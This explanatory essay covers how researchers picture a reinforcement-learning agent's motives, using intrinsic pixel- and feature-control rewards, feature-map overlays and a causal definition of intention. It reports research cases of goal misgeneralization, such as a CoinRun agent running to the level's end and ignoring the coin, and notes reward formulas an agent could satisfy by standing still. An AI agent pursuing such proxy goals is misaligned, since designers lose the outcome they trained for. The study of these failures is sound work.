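# Picturing what a reinforcement learning agent is motivated by: activation overlays and selected image patches

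## What a picture of an agent's motivation would have to show

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to act in ways that bring it reward. Researchers have used it to train agents to play video games from the screen image alone. As they play, some of these agents also pick a region of the screen or an internal feature and earn reward for changing it. Researchers have drawn these picks over the game frames and inferred the agent's motives from the resulting pictures. To judge such an inference, a reader has to know something about how the agent learns and decide what it means for a program to have a motive.

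### Learning from reward

At each step, the agent receives an observation (in a video game, the current frame) and chooses an action, such as jumping or moving left. The environment then returns a new observation and a number, the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that turns what it observes into an action. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), a policy can also give a probability for each action.

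Training adjusts the policy to increase the return, which is the discounted sum of future rewards (Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues, 2016, *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*). Discounting multiplies a reward *i* steps away by γ^*i*, where γ is a number a little below 1. With γ at 0.99, a common setting, a reward 70 steps away counts for about half as much as an immediate one.

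In many agents, one neural network produces both the policy and a value estimate, which is a prediction of the return from the present situation. Training makes an action more likely in similar situations if it leads to a better return than estimated, and less likely if the return is worse. This works well when rewards are frequent. If no reward ever arrives, the return is always zero and the estimate settles at zero, so no action turns out better than estimated.

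The Atari 2600 game Montezuma's Revenge is the standard example of this problem. The player guides an explorer through a first level of 24 rooms, collecting keys and avoiding traps, and scores nothing until the explorer reaches the first key. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018) breaks the route to that key into five stages: down a ladder, down a rope, down a second ladder, over a skull and up a third ladder. The chance of reaching the key is the product of the chances of completing each stage, so if each were one in ten, the explorer would reach the key once in 100,000 attempts. Salimans and Chen report that random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps.

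*Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) reports that reaching the key takes about 70 separate decisions. In its comparison, three established agents that learn only from the score (DQN, Rainbow and IQN) each had a median score of 0, while the human reference score was 4,753.

One remedy is to reward the agent for something besides points. Points are extrinsic reward, since they come from the task itself. Intrinsic reward is computed from the agent's own observations or activations, regardless of the score. For example, designers might reward the agent for reaching frames unlike those it has seen before. According to the survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a common way to combine the two is to train the agent on a weighted sum of them. The term "intrinsic motivation" comes from psychology, but here it refers to a formula that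 the designers wrote.

Intrinsic reward is no longer the most successful approach to this game. Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, list scores between 8,152 and roughly 14,500 for earlier agents that relied on it. Their method averaged 196,312. It saves game states, keeps returning to the most promising ones, and only then trains a policy on the routes it has found, so it needs a simulator that can restore saved states. Intrinsic reward is still attractive for picturing motives, because it can give the agent something to pursue at a location on the screen, which a researcher can draw.

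### From a frame to feature maps

The internal features come from the network's convolutional layers, which process the image. *Feature Control as Intrinsic Motivation for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Dilokthanakul, Pawlowski and colleagues, 2017) uses a small, typical network of this kind. Its agents earn intrinsic reward for changing a chosen patch of the screen or a chosen feature.

The network's input is a frame of 84 by 84 pixels, with three colour values per pixel. The first layer has 16 filters, each a block of 8 by 8 by 3 weights, or 192 numbers. The layer places a filter over the top left corner of the frame, multiplies each colour value there by the corresponding weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function to get one activation. It then shifts the filter four pixels at a time, repeating the calculation at each position until it has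 covered the frame. The activations form a grid called the filter's feature map (some papers call it a channel). An activation is high where the image under the filter resembles the pattern in the filter's weights, perhaps a vertical edge or a patch of one colour.

If the filters stay inside the frame, each of these 16 grids measures 20 by 20. The second layer runs 32 filters over the stack of grids, each 4 by 4 and moving two cells at a time, to produce 32 feature maps of 9 by 9. Each cell in these maps depends on a 20-by-20-pixel square of the original frame, and neighbouring squares overlap. Later layers combine all 32 maps with a memory of earlier steps to produce the policy and the value estimate.

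A feature map therefore keeps the layout of the frame, so someone can enlarge it and lay it over the game. But it is coarse, with 81 numbers for 7,056 pixels. Training sets each filter's weights without anyone specifying what the filter should respond to, so a given map may respond to ladders, to the explorer, or to some mixture that has no name.

### Three meanings of "motivated by"

In the simplest sense, an agent is motivated by its training reward. For an agent trained only on points, that reward is points. It is part of the training set-up and stays the same throughout play, so anyone with the code can look it up without a picture.

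Motivation can also mean the subgoal that the agent has currently selected. Some agents have a meta-controller that picks a subgoal every so often and a sub-controller that picks every action. The subgoal is a variable in the program, so a researcher can record it exactly and draw it on the frame. This record doesn't show whether the agent's actions serve the subgoal.

Lintunen and Machado use "preferences" in a related way. Their agent chooses among 18 single actions and 10 learned behaviours that run for several steps. They counted how often its network chose one of the longer behaviours in each room of Montezuma's Revenge, and treated any rate above 36%, the rate expected from random choice, as a preference. This measures selection precisely but gives little evidence of which outcome the agent selected the behaviour for.

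Most people who ask what an agent is after probably mean a third thing, the outcome that its computation steers towards when circumstances change. Only an experiment can find that outcome. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes one with CoinRun, a game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and during training it always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers placed it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the end. (A maze agent that had always found its cheese in one corner went wrong in a similar way.) Because reaching the coin and going right had coincided during training, watching the agent play those levels could not have shown that it steered towards the right rather than the coin. Putting the coin in a random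 place in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

### Attention and belief

None of these meanings is the same as what the agent looks at. An explorer that jumps over a skull has to respond to it, so a heatmap of the pixels that affect the explorer's next action should highlight the skull, even though the explorer is trying to avoid it.

Langosco and colleagues compared the CoinRun agent's value estimate on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin in view, and the coin made no discernible difference. They also made heatmaps of the pixels to which the value estimate was most sensitive. The heatmaps highlighted the wall at the end of the level at least as strongly as the coin. Someone who saw only the bright spot on the coin could easily have concluded that the agent valued the coin.

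In the same experiments, the value estimate was highest when the agent stood against the end wall. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent kept moving right and passed through it in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, leaving the position with the highest value estimate. Pictures based on the value estimate and on the policy could therefore show different goals for the same agent.

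Belief is also distinct, and here it means whatever the agent's computation registers about the scene, correctly or not. If the explorer walks into a skull, it may be steering towards skulls or it may have failed to register that one was there, and its behaviour is the same in both cases.

### A definition of intention

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers a definition that distinguishes these things. It uses a causal model, a diagram whose arrows show which variables affect which others. The variables include the agent's decision, its outcomes, and a utility, which measures how well things turn out for the agent. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome of its action if another action would have been just as good with that outcome guaranteed.

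In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob intended to get the money, because he would have had no reason to light the fire if the money were coming anyway. He knew the car would burn but did not intend to destroy it, since he would still have lit the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

In the formal version, an agent that follows policy π intends a set of outcomes *Y* in a set of situations *W* if there is an alternative policy π̂ such that

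$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}\big[U_{Y_{\pi}\mid W}\big]$$

and no smaller *Y* or *W* would do. On the left is the utility the agent can expect from its actual policy. On the right is what it could expect from the alternative if, in the situations *W*, the outcomes *Y* still came out as they would have under π. If the alternative is then at least as good, producing *Y* was the reason for preferring π.

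The condition about smaller sets excludes side effects from *Y*. Suppose Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good and to cut her taxes, and none of these reasons would have been enough on its own. All three belong in *Y*, but the newsletter she now receives does not, because leaving it out changes nothing.

The definition covers means as well as ends. A robot that fetches coffee also intends to get the beans, since it would skip that step if the beans were already there. A picture could therefore correctly show a ladder as a means without showing anything about the key. The definition also uses the agent's own causal model, so intention depends on what the agent believes. Ward and colleagues illustrate this with an old case from philosophy in which Louis, driving to his uncle's house to murder him, accidentally runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. Louis did not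 intend this death, even though he wanted his uncle dead.

To count as evidence of intention in this sense, a picture would have to identify an outcome. A bright patch over the ladder in Montezuma's Revenge would identify only a place, where the agent might intend to reach the ladder, climb it or make the pixels around it flicker. The outcome would also have to be one the agent believes it can influence. A timer that counts down whatever the explorer does cannot qualify, even if the picture highlights it.

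The largest gap is that the definition concerns what the agent would do if the outcome were going to happen anyway, while a frame shows only what did happen. Saulières sorts methods of explaining these agents by whether they explain a whole policy, a stretch of play or a single action. An overlay on one frame belongs with the methods that explain a single action, but attributing a motive to an agent is a claim about how it would act across many situations.

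An intervention, a deliberate change to the game or to the network, can supply the missing evidence. Ward and colleagues give a behavioural version of their definition, which tests whether the agent changes its policy when the outcome is fixed. In CoinRun, they put the coin directly in front of the agent from the original training. It still headed for the end of the level, so getting the coin was not, on its own, its reason for going there. The agents that Shah, Varma and colleagues trained on more varied coin positions for *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) went after the coin wherever it lay, so by the same test they intended to get it.

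The test has weaknesses. Placing a coin in front of an agent does not quite guarantee that the agent will get it, and checking every smaller set of outcomes is infeasible. Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural version agrees with the original one, but only for an agent that acts optimally under every intervention and changes its policy only when that makes it strictly better off. A trained game player is unlikely to meet both conditions.

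An intervention can also change what the agent believes. When Ward and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, it complied. When they added that the user already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. But the extra words may have led the model to recognise what it was translating, or shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. The test does not show which explanation is right, though it is still much better than looking at a frame and guessing.

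Pictures of an agent's motives are made, interpreted and sometimes tested in a series of steps, any of which can go wrong. The agent, or part of it, makes a choice. A researcher draws that choice on the game frame, and a viewer infers a motive from the drawing. To test the inference, someone changes the game or the network's activations and checks whether the behaviour changes as that motive would imply.

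## Rewarding an agent for changing a chosen patch or feature

In 2016, Jaderberg and colleagues gave a game-playing agent hundreds of extra tasks, each with its own reward for affecting a small part of what the agent saw or computed. They hypothesized that an agent able to control its future experiences could achieve any other goal, including a high score.

One group of tasks, called pixel control, used the central 80 by 80 pixels of the frame, divided into 400 cells of four by four pixels. A cell's reward at each step was the average absolute change in its colour values since the previous frame. For every cell, the network learned to estimate how much change would follow from each possible action, with later changes discounted. Another group, called feature control, used the 2,592 activations in the network's second convolutional layer. Each task's reward was the value of one activation,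 so the goal was to make that activation as high as possible.

The agent chose every action with its main policy, which learned from the score. It learned the extra tasks by Q-learning from a store of its 2,000 most recent steps. Q-learning can work out the value of one way of behaving from a record of another, so the agent could learn these tasks without acting on them. They influenced the main policy only indirectly, by training the convolutional and memory layers it also used.

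The indirect influence was large. The average score on 13 levels of Labyrinth, a first-person 3D game, rose from 54% to 87% of an expert human's, although the full agent also had two other training aids unrelated to control. A comparison on three of the levels is better evidence for pixel control itself. Learning to control changes in the image worked better there than learning to predict them, and prediction worked better than reconstructing the image. Jaderberg and colleagues tried feature control on only one level, where it also helped.

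Extra tasks of this kind are still common. *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes them as additional outputs that are used only in training and do not affect how the finished agent acts. This seriously limits what they can show about motives. All 400 pixel tasks run at once and the agent selects none of them, so a heatmap of the estimates would show where the agent could make the screen change, not where it was trying to.

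### A meta-controller that picks the target

Jaderberg and colleagues suggested that future research could use the learned behaviours directly. Dilokthanakul and colleagues took up the idea the following year. Their agent picks one patch or one feature map at a time, and this choice affects what it does next.

Both agents build on A3C, in which several copies of an agent play at once and pool their updates. The 2017 agent adds a second memory layer for the meta-controller.

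1. Every 100 steps, the meta-controller picks a subgoal. Its inputs include its previous pick and the game reward collected since then.
2. The program writes the pick as a one-hot code, a list of zeros with a single 1 whose position identifies the subgoal. In the pixel-control version the list has 37 entries: 36 for the patches, which form a six-by-six grid of squares 14 pixels wide, and one for a "no-op" that pays no intrinsic reward. In the feature-control version it has 32 entries, one for each feature map in the second convolutional layer.
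3. For the next 100 steps, the sub-controller receives this code along with the processed frame, its previous action and its previous reward. It chooses every action.
4. At each of those steps, the program computes an intrinsic reward for the selected patch or map and adds it to the sub-controller's reward.

At the start of training, the sub-controller has not learned to connect the code with places on the screen, and a 1 in the seventeenth position does not itself indicate where patch 17 is. But jumping around in patch 17 earns much more reward when that entry is 1 than when it is 0, so training gradually makes the behaviour more likely under that code.

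The meta-controller learns only from the game's score and earns nothing when the sub-controller changes the patch. It will come to pick patch 17 more often if points tend to follow. The recorded pick is the same whether points follow because the patch covers a ladder that the explorer has to climb, or because the code has become associated with some useful habit, such as walking right, that has nothing to do with the ladder.

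Each subgoal also lasts a fixed 100 steps, even if the explorer reaches the patch after 15. *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent agent for the dungeon game NetHack, in which the upper level also decides how long each choice lasts, from 1 to 128 steps. It chooses weights on five ready-made rewards, for things like revealing more of the map, eating food or finding better armour. A researcher could read off those weights as exactly as a patch number, but couldn't draw them on the screen because they have no location there.

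Matthews and colleagues also give some reason for caution about the whole approach. They write that researchers still overwhelmingly choose single-level agents. Their own two-level agent did better than its single-level rivals, but changing how far ahead the upper level looked made little difference. They attribute the gain to better exploration rather than to long-term reasoning, the usual justification for a hierarchy.

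### The reward for a patch

For pixel control, the intrinsic reward for patch *k* is

$$r^{int}(k) = \eta\,\frac{\lVert h_k \odot (s_t - s_{t-1})\rVert^2}{\lVert s_t - s_{t-1}\rVert^2}$$

The current frame is *s*<sub>t</sub> and the previous one is *s*<sub>t−1</sub>, so their difference is the change in each colour value. The mask *h*<sub>k</sub> is an 84-by-84 grid with ones inside the patch and zeros elsewhere. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, which sets every change outside the patch to zero. The double bars with the exponent 2 mean "square all the entries and add them up". The constant η sets the size of the reward, and Dilokthanakul and colleagues used 0.05.

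The fraction is therefore the patch's share of all the change on the screen, and the reward lies between 0 and 0.05. Suppose the explorer jumps inside the chosen patch and produces 300 units of squared change, while a skull rolling elsewhere produces 100. The patch's share is 300/400, so the reward is 0.0375. If the skull had been still, the same jump would have earned the full 0.05.

The agent can therefore earn more by changing the patch or by keeping the rest of the screen still. The total amount of change doesn't matter, so a single flickering pixel in the patch earns the full reward if nothing else on the screen changes. If nothing changes at all, the formula gives zero divided by zero, and the program needs a separate rule. Since the explorer is often one of the main moving things in the frame, moving about inside the patch both changes the patch and keeps the rest of the screen stiller.

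The formula can reward the agent for doing nothing when the patch covers something that moves by itself. If the skull rolls back and forth inside the patch, any movement by the explorer elsewhere reduces the patch's share, so the agent would earn most by standing still. Someone who saw a square drawn over the skull might wrongly conclude that the agent was trying to reach the skull or planning to attack it.

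A practical advantage of division is that it gives a share, which is on the same scale in every game. Jaderberg and colleagues used the raw amount of pixel change, which differs a great deal between Atari games. They had to search over a range of weights for the pixel-control task, and the range was lower for Atari than for Labyrinth.

### The reward for a feature map

The feature-control reward has the same form:

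$$r^{int}(k) = \eta\,\frac{\lvert f_k(s_t) - f_k(s_{t-1})\rvert}{\sum_{k'} \lvert f_{k'}(s_t) - f_{k'}(s_{t-1})\rvert}$$

Here *f*<sub>k</sub> is the mean of the 81 activations in feature map *k*. The numerator is the absolute change in that mean from one step to the next, and the denominator is the sum of these changes over all 32 maps.

Suppose the meta-controller has picked map 7, whose mean activation rises from 0.20 to 0.26 while the means of the other 31 maps change by a total of 0.18. Map 7's share of the total change is 0.06/0.24, or a quarter, and the reward is 0.0125. If the other maps changed by only 0.02 in total, the share would be three quarters and the reward 0.0375. A fall from 0.26 back to 0.20 gives the same reward as the rise, so an agent could earn a lot of reward by switching on and off whatever the map responds to.

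Taking the mean also discards all information about location. Suppose map 7 responds only to the explorer, with one cell at 8.1 and the other 80 at zero, so its mean is 0.1. If the explorer walks across the room and the active cell moves with him, the mean stays at 0.1 and the agent earns nothing, even though the enlarged map shows a bright spot moving across the frame. The agent does earn a reward when the spot appears, disappears, grows or fades.

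Bengio, Thomas and colleagues (2017) introduced the formula in *Independently Controllable Features* and called the ratio "selectivity". They wanted a network to discover which aspects of an agent's surroundings the agent could control separately, such as the position of one object among several. They paired each feature with its own policy and divided by the change in all the features, so that the ratio would be highest when only the paired feature changed. In a toy world with a single square that could move in four directions, the network learned features that tracked the square's horizontal and vertical position. Without the selectivity term, the same network could reconstruct the picture equally well but did not learn those features explicitly.

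Bengio and colleagues used the ratio to adjust the features themselves and make them more selective, while Dilokthanakul and colleagues used it only as a reward and trained the filters on the usual policy and value errors. That training doesn't push each map to respond to one controllable thing. If every movement of the explorer changes ten maps by equal amounts, the agent can never earn more than a tenth of the maximum reward for any of them.

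Bengio and colleagues also describe a directed version that drops the absolute value in the numerator, so the policy has to increase the feature. This is closer to the 2016 form of feature control, in which Jaderberg and colleagues rewarded high activation. Under the 2017 formula, a bright patch in the chosen map could just as easily be something the agent is about to make disappear.

### Adding the game's own reward

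The sub-controller also earns points from the game. Its total reward at each step is

$$r_t = \beta\, r_t^{ext} + (1-\beta)\, r_t^{int}$$

where β is a number between 0 and 1. With β at 0, only the subgoal pays. With β at 1, the sub-controller still receives the code but earns nothing for acting on it. Dilokthanakul and colleagues used 0.75 for most of their later experiments, after trying five values.

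The game's reward is also clipped to the range from −1 to 1, so 100 points and 1,000 points both count as 1. With β at 0.75, such a reward adds 0.75 to the total, while perfect control of a patch adds at most 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0125 per step. One such game reward therefore adds as much to the total as 60 steps of perfect control.

The patch still matters, because perfect control for all 100 steps would add up to 1.25, which is more than one game reward. Whether the agent should leave the patch depends on how far away the points are. Suppose it has perfect control and can keep it indefinitely, but could leave to collect a key and return, with the trip taking equally long each way. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Dilokthanakul and colleagues used, leaving earns more discounted reward than staying if the key is less than about 29 steps away. If the agent captures only half of the change on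 the screen, which is probably more realistic, the limit is about 57 steps.

A well-trained sub-controller should therefore abandon the chosen patch when a key is close enough. This need not mean it has misinterpreted the code, because β sets the relative weight of the patch and the key in its reward. A drawing of the patch shows only part of that reward, and with these settings the other part can easily be larger.

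Researchers generally choose such weights by trial and error. *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual practice as a fixed, manually tuned coefficient whose value can strongly affect learning. (Its β multiplies the intrinsic reward, so a higher β gives more weight to the agent's own signal, the reverse of the convention above.) The best balance may also differ between tasks or stages of training.

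*Learning and Exploiting Multiple Subgoals for Fast Exploration in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Xing, 2019) describes a follow-up agent that keeps both formulas but gives the sub-controller three subgoals at once: a patch, a feature map and a direction to move in. Moving in the right direction earns 0.01. The three intrinsic rewards are added together, and the agent can earn any one of them without the others. In Montezuma's Revenge, versions with one, two and three subgoals all reached the same final score, but those with fewer subgoals needed much more training. A square on the frame would show only one of the agent's three current subgoals.

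### Rewards that shift as the network learns

Unlike the pixel-control formula, the feature-control formula can give different rewards for the same two frames, because the filters that produce the feature maps are still changing. After a few thousand updates, map 7 may respond less to those frames, and the step that earned 0.0125 in the example above may earn 0.005. The sub-controller then has to relearn which actions are rewarded under that code. The meta-controller has a similar problem, since the behaviour that follows each of its choices keeps changing too.

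In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) discuss the same difficulty for a different intrinsic reward, which an agent gets for reaching situations that its network predicts badly. They argue that rewards that change over time make learning harder, and that designers should keep the features behind them as stable as possible. Raw pixels and the features of an untrained network with random weights are stable, while learned features change during training. Even so, in their experiments one kind of learned feature did better than random features in 55% of the Atari games, so a changing reward can still be worth using.

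The results for the 2017 agent fit this fairly well. The pixel-control version learned faster, but the feature-control version generally scored higher after 100 million frames. Dilokthanakul and colleagues think the feature maps needed time to become useful before the meta-controller's choices could matter.

The feature-control agent also suffered from what Dilokthanakul and colleagues call catastrophic drops in performance during training. To reduce them, they lengthened the sequences of consecutive steps used to train the sub-controller from 20 steps to 100. When an agent has a memory, training can use an error at the end of a sequence to correct how the network handles earlier steps, but only those within the same sequence. They expected the longer sequences to make the network update less often, which would keep the features steadier, and to let corrections reach further into the past.

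In Montezuma's Revenge, the longer sequences led to a much higher score. In Frostbite, another Atari game, they removed the agent's advantage over the baseline. Dilokthanakul and colleagues suggest that training in Frostbite was already stable, so less frequent updates only slowed it. That is plausible, but the experiment changed both how often updates happened and how far the corrections reached, so we can't tell which change helped in Montezuma's Revenge.

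The code that Dilokthanakul, Kaplanis and colleagues released includes a more direct remedy, which is to compute the intrinsic reward with a target network, a technique borrowed from the Atari agent DQN. A target network is a second copy of the network that lags behind the one in training, so the reward stays steadier while the agent learns. The researchers report that this further improved stability, which supports the idea that shifting features were at least part of the problem.

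A feature map that responds to the key at one point in training may respond to something else later, so any label based on a picture of the map applies only to the version of the network that produced the picture.

A more recent method, from *Going Beyond State-Reaching* (Bagaria, De Mello Koch and Konidaris, 2026), avoids moving targets by fixing each subgoal when the agent creates it. The agent looks for unusually novel frames. In Montezuma's Revenge, a ready-made image model divides such a frame into objects, and a second calculation estimates how much each object contributed to the novelty. The agent stores image crops of the few that contributed most. It then earns a reward of 1 whenever those parts of the screen match the stored crops, whatever the rest of the screen looks like.

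One of these subgoals is met when the player has the sword near two skulls, and another when the player appears in a particular part of the screen, in any room. The agent ended with a higher score in Montezuma's Revenge than two agents without subgoals and a version that had to match the entire image. Bagaria and colleagues draw the stored regions as boxes on the frame. Such a box specifies an outcome more fully than a patch chosen for pixel control does, because the stored crop shows what the region should look like. But some of the boxes enclose moving enemies, which the agent cannot control, and it might collect the reward for those by waiting.

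## Drawing the choice on the game frame

A researcher can show an agent's current subgoal by drawing it on the screen while the agent plays. Dilokthanakul and colleagues published four sequences of screenshots from Montezuma's Revenge with the subgoal drawn on them. In the two from the pixel-control agent, a white square marks the chosen patch. In the two from the feature-control agent, a white cloud marks where the chosen feature map is active.

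### Four sequences from Montezuma's Revenge

In the first sequence, the explorer moves to the white square and jumps around inside it. Dilokthanakul and colleagues read this as the sub-controller earning its intrinsic reward. This is the most believable of the four readings, because the square marks exactly what the meta-controller picked, the formula rewards jumping there, and it's hard to see what else the jumping would achieve.

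In the second sequence, the square covers the ladder that the explorer has to climb to get the key, and he moves to it. The meta-controller then picks a different patch, but the explorer ignores it and takes the key, which scores points. Dilokthanakul and colleagues conclude that the sub-controller needs extrinsic reward too, so that it is "not completely at the mercy of the meta-controller". That fits the combined reward, in which a nearby key can outweigh a patch. But since the ladder is on the way to the key, the first half of the sequence would look the same if the explorer had been heading for the key all along.

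The third sequence shows the feature-control agent collecting the key in the first room. The cloud lies in front of the explorer, along the path to the key. In the paper's interpretation, the chosen map implicitly encourages the explorer to move towards the key, because the agent earns reward by changing the map's activations as much as it can.

In the fourth sequence, the explorer collects a sword in another room, and the cloud appears only after he takes it. Dilokthanakul and colleagues contrast this with the third sequence, where the cloud covers the whole route. They take the difference as a sign that different types of feature can develop into useful subgoals, and the sword sequence as evidence that some feature maps respond to the completion of an intuitive subgoal.

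They also warn that the feature-control agent is much harder to interpret, because a viewer would have to know what the chosen map encodes. The sequences are examples and don't show how often the agent behaved in these ways. Unlike the squares, the clouds depend on several decisions about how to draw them.

### From a feature map to a cloud

Dilokthanakul and colleagues describe their method in one sentence, saying that they upsampled the selected feature map and overlaid it on the raw input. Repeating this takes roughly five steps.

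1. Pick the map. The program already has a record of which of the 32 maps the meta-controller selected.
2. Rescale its values. An activation can be 0.3 or 30, but brightness on a screen runs from black to white, so the values have to fit between 0 and 1.
3. Interpolate, which means filling in values between the cells of the coarse grid.
4. Stretch the result to the shape of the screen. The agent's input is a square of 84 by 84 pixels, while the original Atari screen is 210 pixels tall and 160 wide.
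5. Blend the result with the frame.

For a white cloud, blending usually means computing each pixel as

$$\text{pixel} = (1-a)\times\text{frame} + a\times\text{white}$$

where *a* is the opacity at that point and grows with the rescaled activation. The guide Matplotlib's *Blend transparency with color in 2D images*, for a popular plotting library, describes this technique of giving every point its own transparency. If *a* can reach 1, the cloud hides whatever is underneath it. The same activation also stands out more over a black background than over a pale object, where adding white makes little difference.

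Published descriptions often leave out some of these steps. *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents* (Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues, 2019) compares nine earlier papers on agents with built-in attention maps. Three enlarged the attention values, three showed them raw, and three used other methods. It marks two of the nine as too vague for a reader to know exactly how the pictures were made.

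### How much of the screen one cell covers

The receptive field of a cell in the second layer is the 20-by-20-pixel square of the input that can affect it. Its size depends only on the filter sizes and the strides, which are the distances the filters move between positions. Together with the input width of 84 pixels, these numbers also determine the width of each layer's grid, which is (84 − 8)/4 + 1 = 20 cells for the first layer and (20 − 4)/2 + 1 = 9 for the second.

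*Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) derives a general formula for the width of the receptive field:

$$r_0 = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L}(k_l-1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}s_i$$

Here *L* is the number of layers, *k*<sub>l</sub> is the filter width in layer *l*, and *s*<sub>i</sub> is the stride in layer *i*. For this network, each receptive field is 1 + 7 + 3 × 4 = 20 pixels wide. The spacing between neighbouring receptive fields is the product of the strides, 4 × 2 = 8 pixels.

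Each input pixel covers 2.5 rows and about 1.9 columns of the original screen, so one cell responds to a rectangle about 50 pixels tall and 38 wide, or nearly 6% of the screen. That rectangle can contain both the explorer and whatever he is standing next to, so a bright cell doesn't show which of them the filter responded to.

Because the receptive fields overlap, a pixel away from the edges lies in four to nine of them. One small object can therefore brighten a block of up to nine cells. Nikulin and colleagues give a similar example from their agent playing the submarine game Seaquest. As soon as part of a target, only a few pixels wide, appeared at the left edge of the screen, the bottom left corner of the attention map lit up.

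The 20-by-20 square probably overstates the area that matters most. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) found in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that influence on a cell follows a bell-shaped curve and is concentrated in a fraction of the full receptive field. The concentration should be milder with only two layers. A pixel in the middle 12 by 12 of the square can reach the cell by four routes through the first layer, compared with one for a pixel in the corner.

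#### Padding and position

The 9-by-9 grid assumes that the filters stay inside the frame. Many networks instead add a border of zeros, called padding, so that filters can hang over the edge. Dilokthanakul and colleagues report their filter sizes and strides but not their padding. They adapted their code from OpenAI's *universe starter agent* (2016), whose convolution function adds padding by default. With that default, the first layer would produce a 21-by-21 grid and the second an 11-by-11 grid, so each map would have 121 cells instead of 81. (The 2,592 activations in the 2016 feature-control agent equal 32 maps of 81, the number expected without padding.)

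With padding, the receptive fields of the edge cells cover less of the game frame. In the 11-by-11 grid, the bottom right cell's receptive field would contain only 10 by 10 real pixels, a quarter of its area, and the rest would be padding.

Padding also affects where the cloud appears. Without it, the centres of the nine receptive fields in a row lie 10, 18, 26, up to 74 pixels from the left edge of the input. Stretching nine equal cells across 84 pixels puts their centres at 4.7, 14, 23.3, up to 79.3. The middle cell is in the right place, but the outermost ones are more than five pixels too close to the edge. On the original screen, this error is about 13 pixels vertically and 10 horizontally. With the 11-by-11 grid, the error would be less than four input pixels.

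Cropping can cause a larger error. OpenAI's code keeps only 160 of the screen's 210 rows, starting 34 rows from the top, and then shrinks the cropped image. Dilokthanakul and colleagues mention resizing the frame but not cropping it. If someone cropped the frame for the network and then stretched the feature map over the full screen, a cloud would appear up to 34 pixels too high near the top and up to 16 too low near the bottom, which could easily move it from one platform to another.

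### How drawing choices change the picture

The simplest way to enlarge the grid is nearest-neighbour interpolation, which gives every pixel the value of the closest cell. If one cell has an activation of 1 and all the others are at 0, the active cell becomes a solid square about nine input pixels wide. According to *Blending/Overlaying images*, a documentation page for the image-processing library imgaug, this method produces rectangular blobs.

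Linear interpolation produces a soft spot about 19 pixels wide, with brightness falling gradually to zero at the centres of the neighbouring cells. The value is 0.5 halfway between the active cell and its neighbour, although no filter produced that number. Cubic interpolation produces a rounder spot, and the values around it can dip slightly below zero.

The cloudlike look therefore comes from the enlargement, and the smooth outline doesn't show that the response is precise or gradual. The enlargement also merges adjacent active cells into a continuous band. The whole screen is only nine cells wide, so if the path that the cloud seems to trace to the key in the third sequence crosses a third of the screen, it is three cells long.

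Nikulin and colleagues instead drew the entire receptive field of every cell, with brightness proportional to the cell's attention value, and added the overlapping squares together. In the example above, the single active cell would appear as a solid 20-by-20 square. This shows the uncertainty about location more accurately, but it makes the middle of the frame too bright relative to the corners. If all 81 cells had the same value, a pixel in the middle would be covered by four to nine squares and a pixel in the corner by only one. Nikulin and colleagues describe their method as a compromise between linear enlargement and gradient maps, which are mathematically sounder but extremely noisy.

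A network with smaller receptive fields would give sharper pictures. Nikulin and colleagues built one and found its maps crisp and easy to interpret, but it generally played worse. In the shooting game BeamRider it averaged 866 points, compared with 6,634 for their coarser version. The small receptive fields may not be the only cause, because they also had to sum the sharper network's features over all locations to fit it into memory, and the coarser network dropped to 3,356 points when they did the same to it. When they moved the attention step to the first layer of the coarser network, where receptive fields are smaller, the scores held up but the pictures became less coherent.

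#### Rescaling

One common rescaling divides every value by the largest one in the frame. The brightest spot is then always fully white, whether its activation is 0.02 or 20. So a map that barely responds to anything in an empty room would look as bright as a map that responds strongly to a key.

Dividing by a frame's own maximum can also make a constant activation appear to change. If a cell's activation stays at 1 while the maximum rises from 2 to 4 between frames, the cell drops from half brightness to a quarter, and a viewer would see that part of the cloud fade.

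Using one maximum for the whole sequence avoids both problems, though a single extreme frame can then make all the others look empty. Dilokthanakul and colleagues do not say whether they divided by each frame's maximum or by a fixed one, so it is unclear why no cloud appeared before the explorer took the sword. Its absence would mean that the map was completely inactive if they used each frame's maximum, but the map might have been weakly active all along if they used a fixed one.

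#### Negative values

Some networks produce negative activations. OpenAI's code follows each convolution with ELU, a function that can give values as low as −1. The more common ReLU function turns negative values into zero, so networks that use it do not have this problem.

A white cloud has no natural way to show negative values. The table compares four ways to draw a map containing the values −0.8, 0 and 0.4.

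| Method | −0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set negative values to zero, then divide by the maximum | No cloud | No cloud | Full white |
| Shift and scale so that the lowest value is 0 and the highest is 1 | No cloud | Two-thirds white | Full white |
| Ignore the minus signs, then divide by the maximum | Full white | No cloud | Half white |
| Use one colour for negative values and another for positive | Full first colour | No colour | Half second colour |

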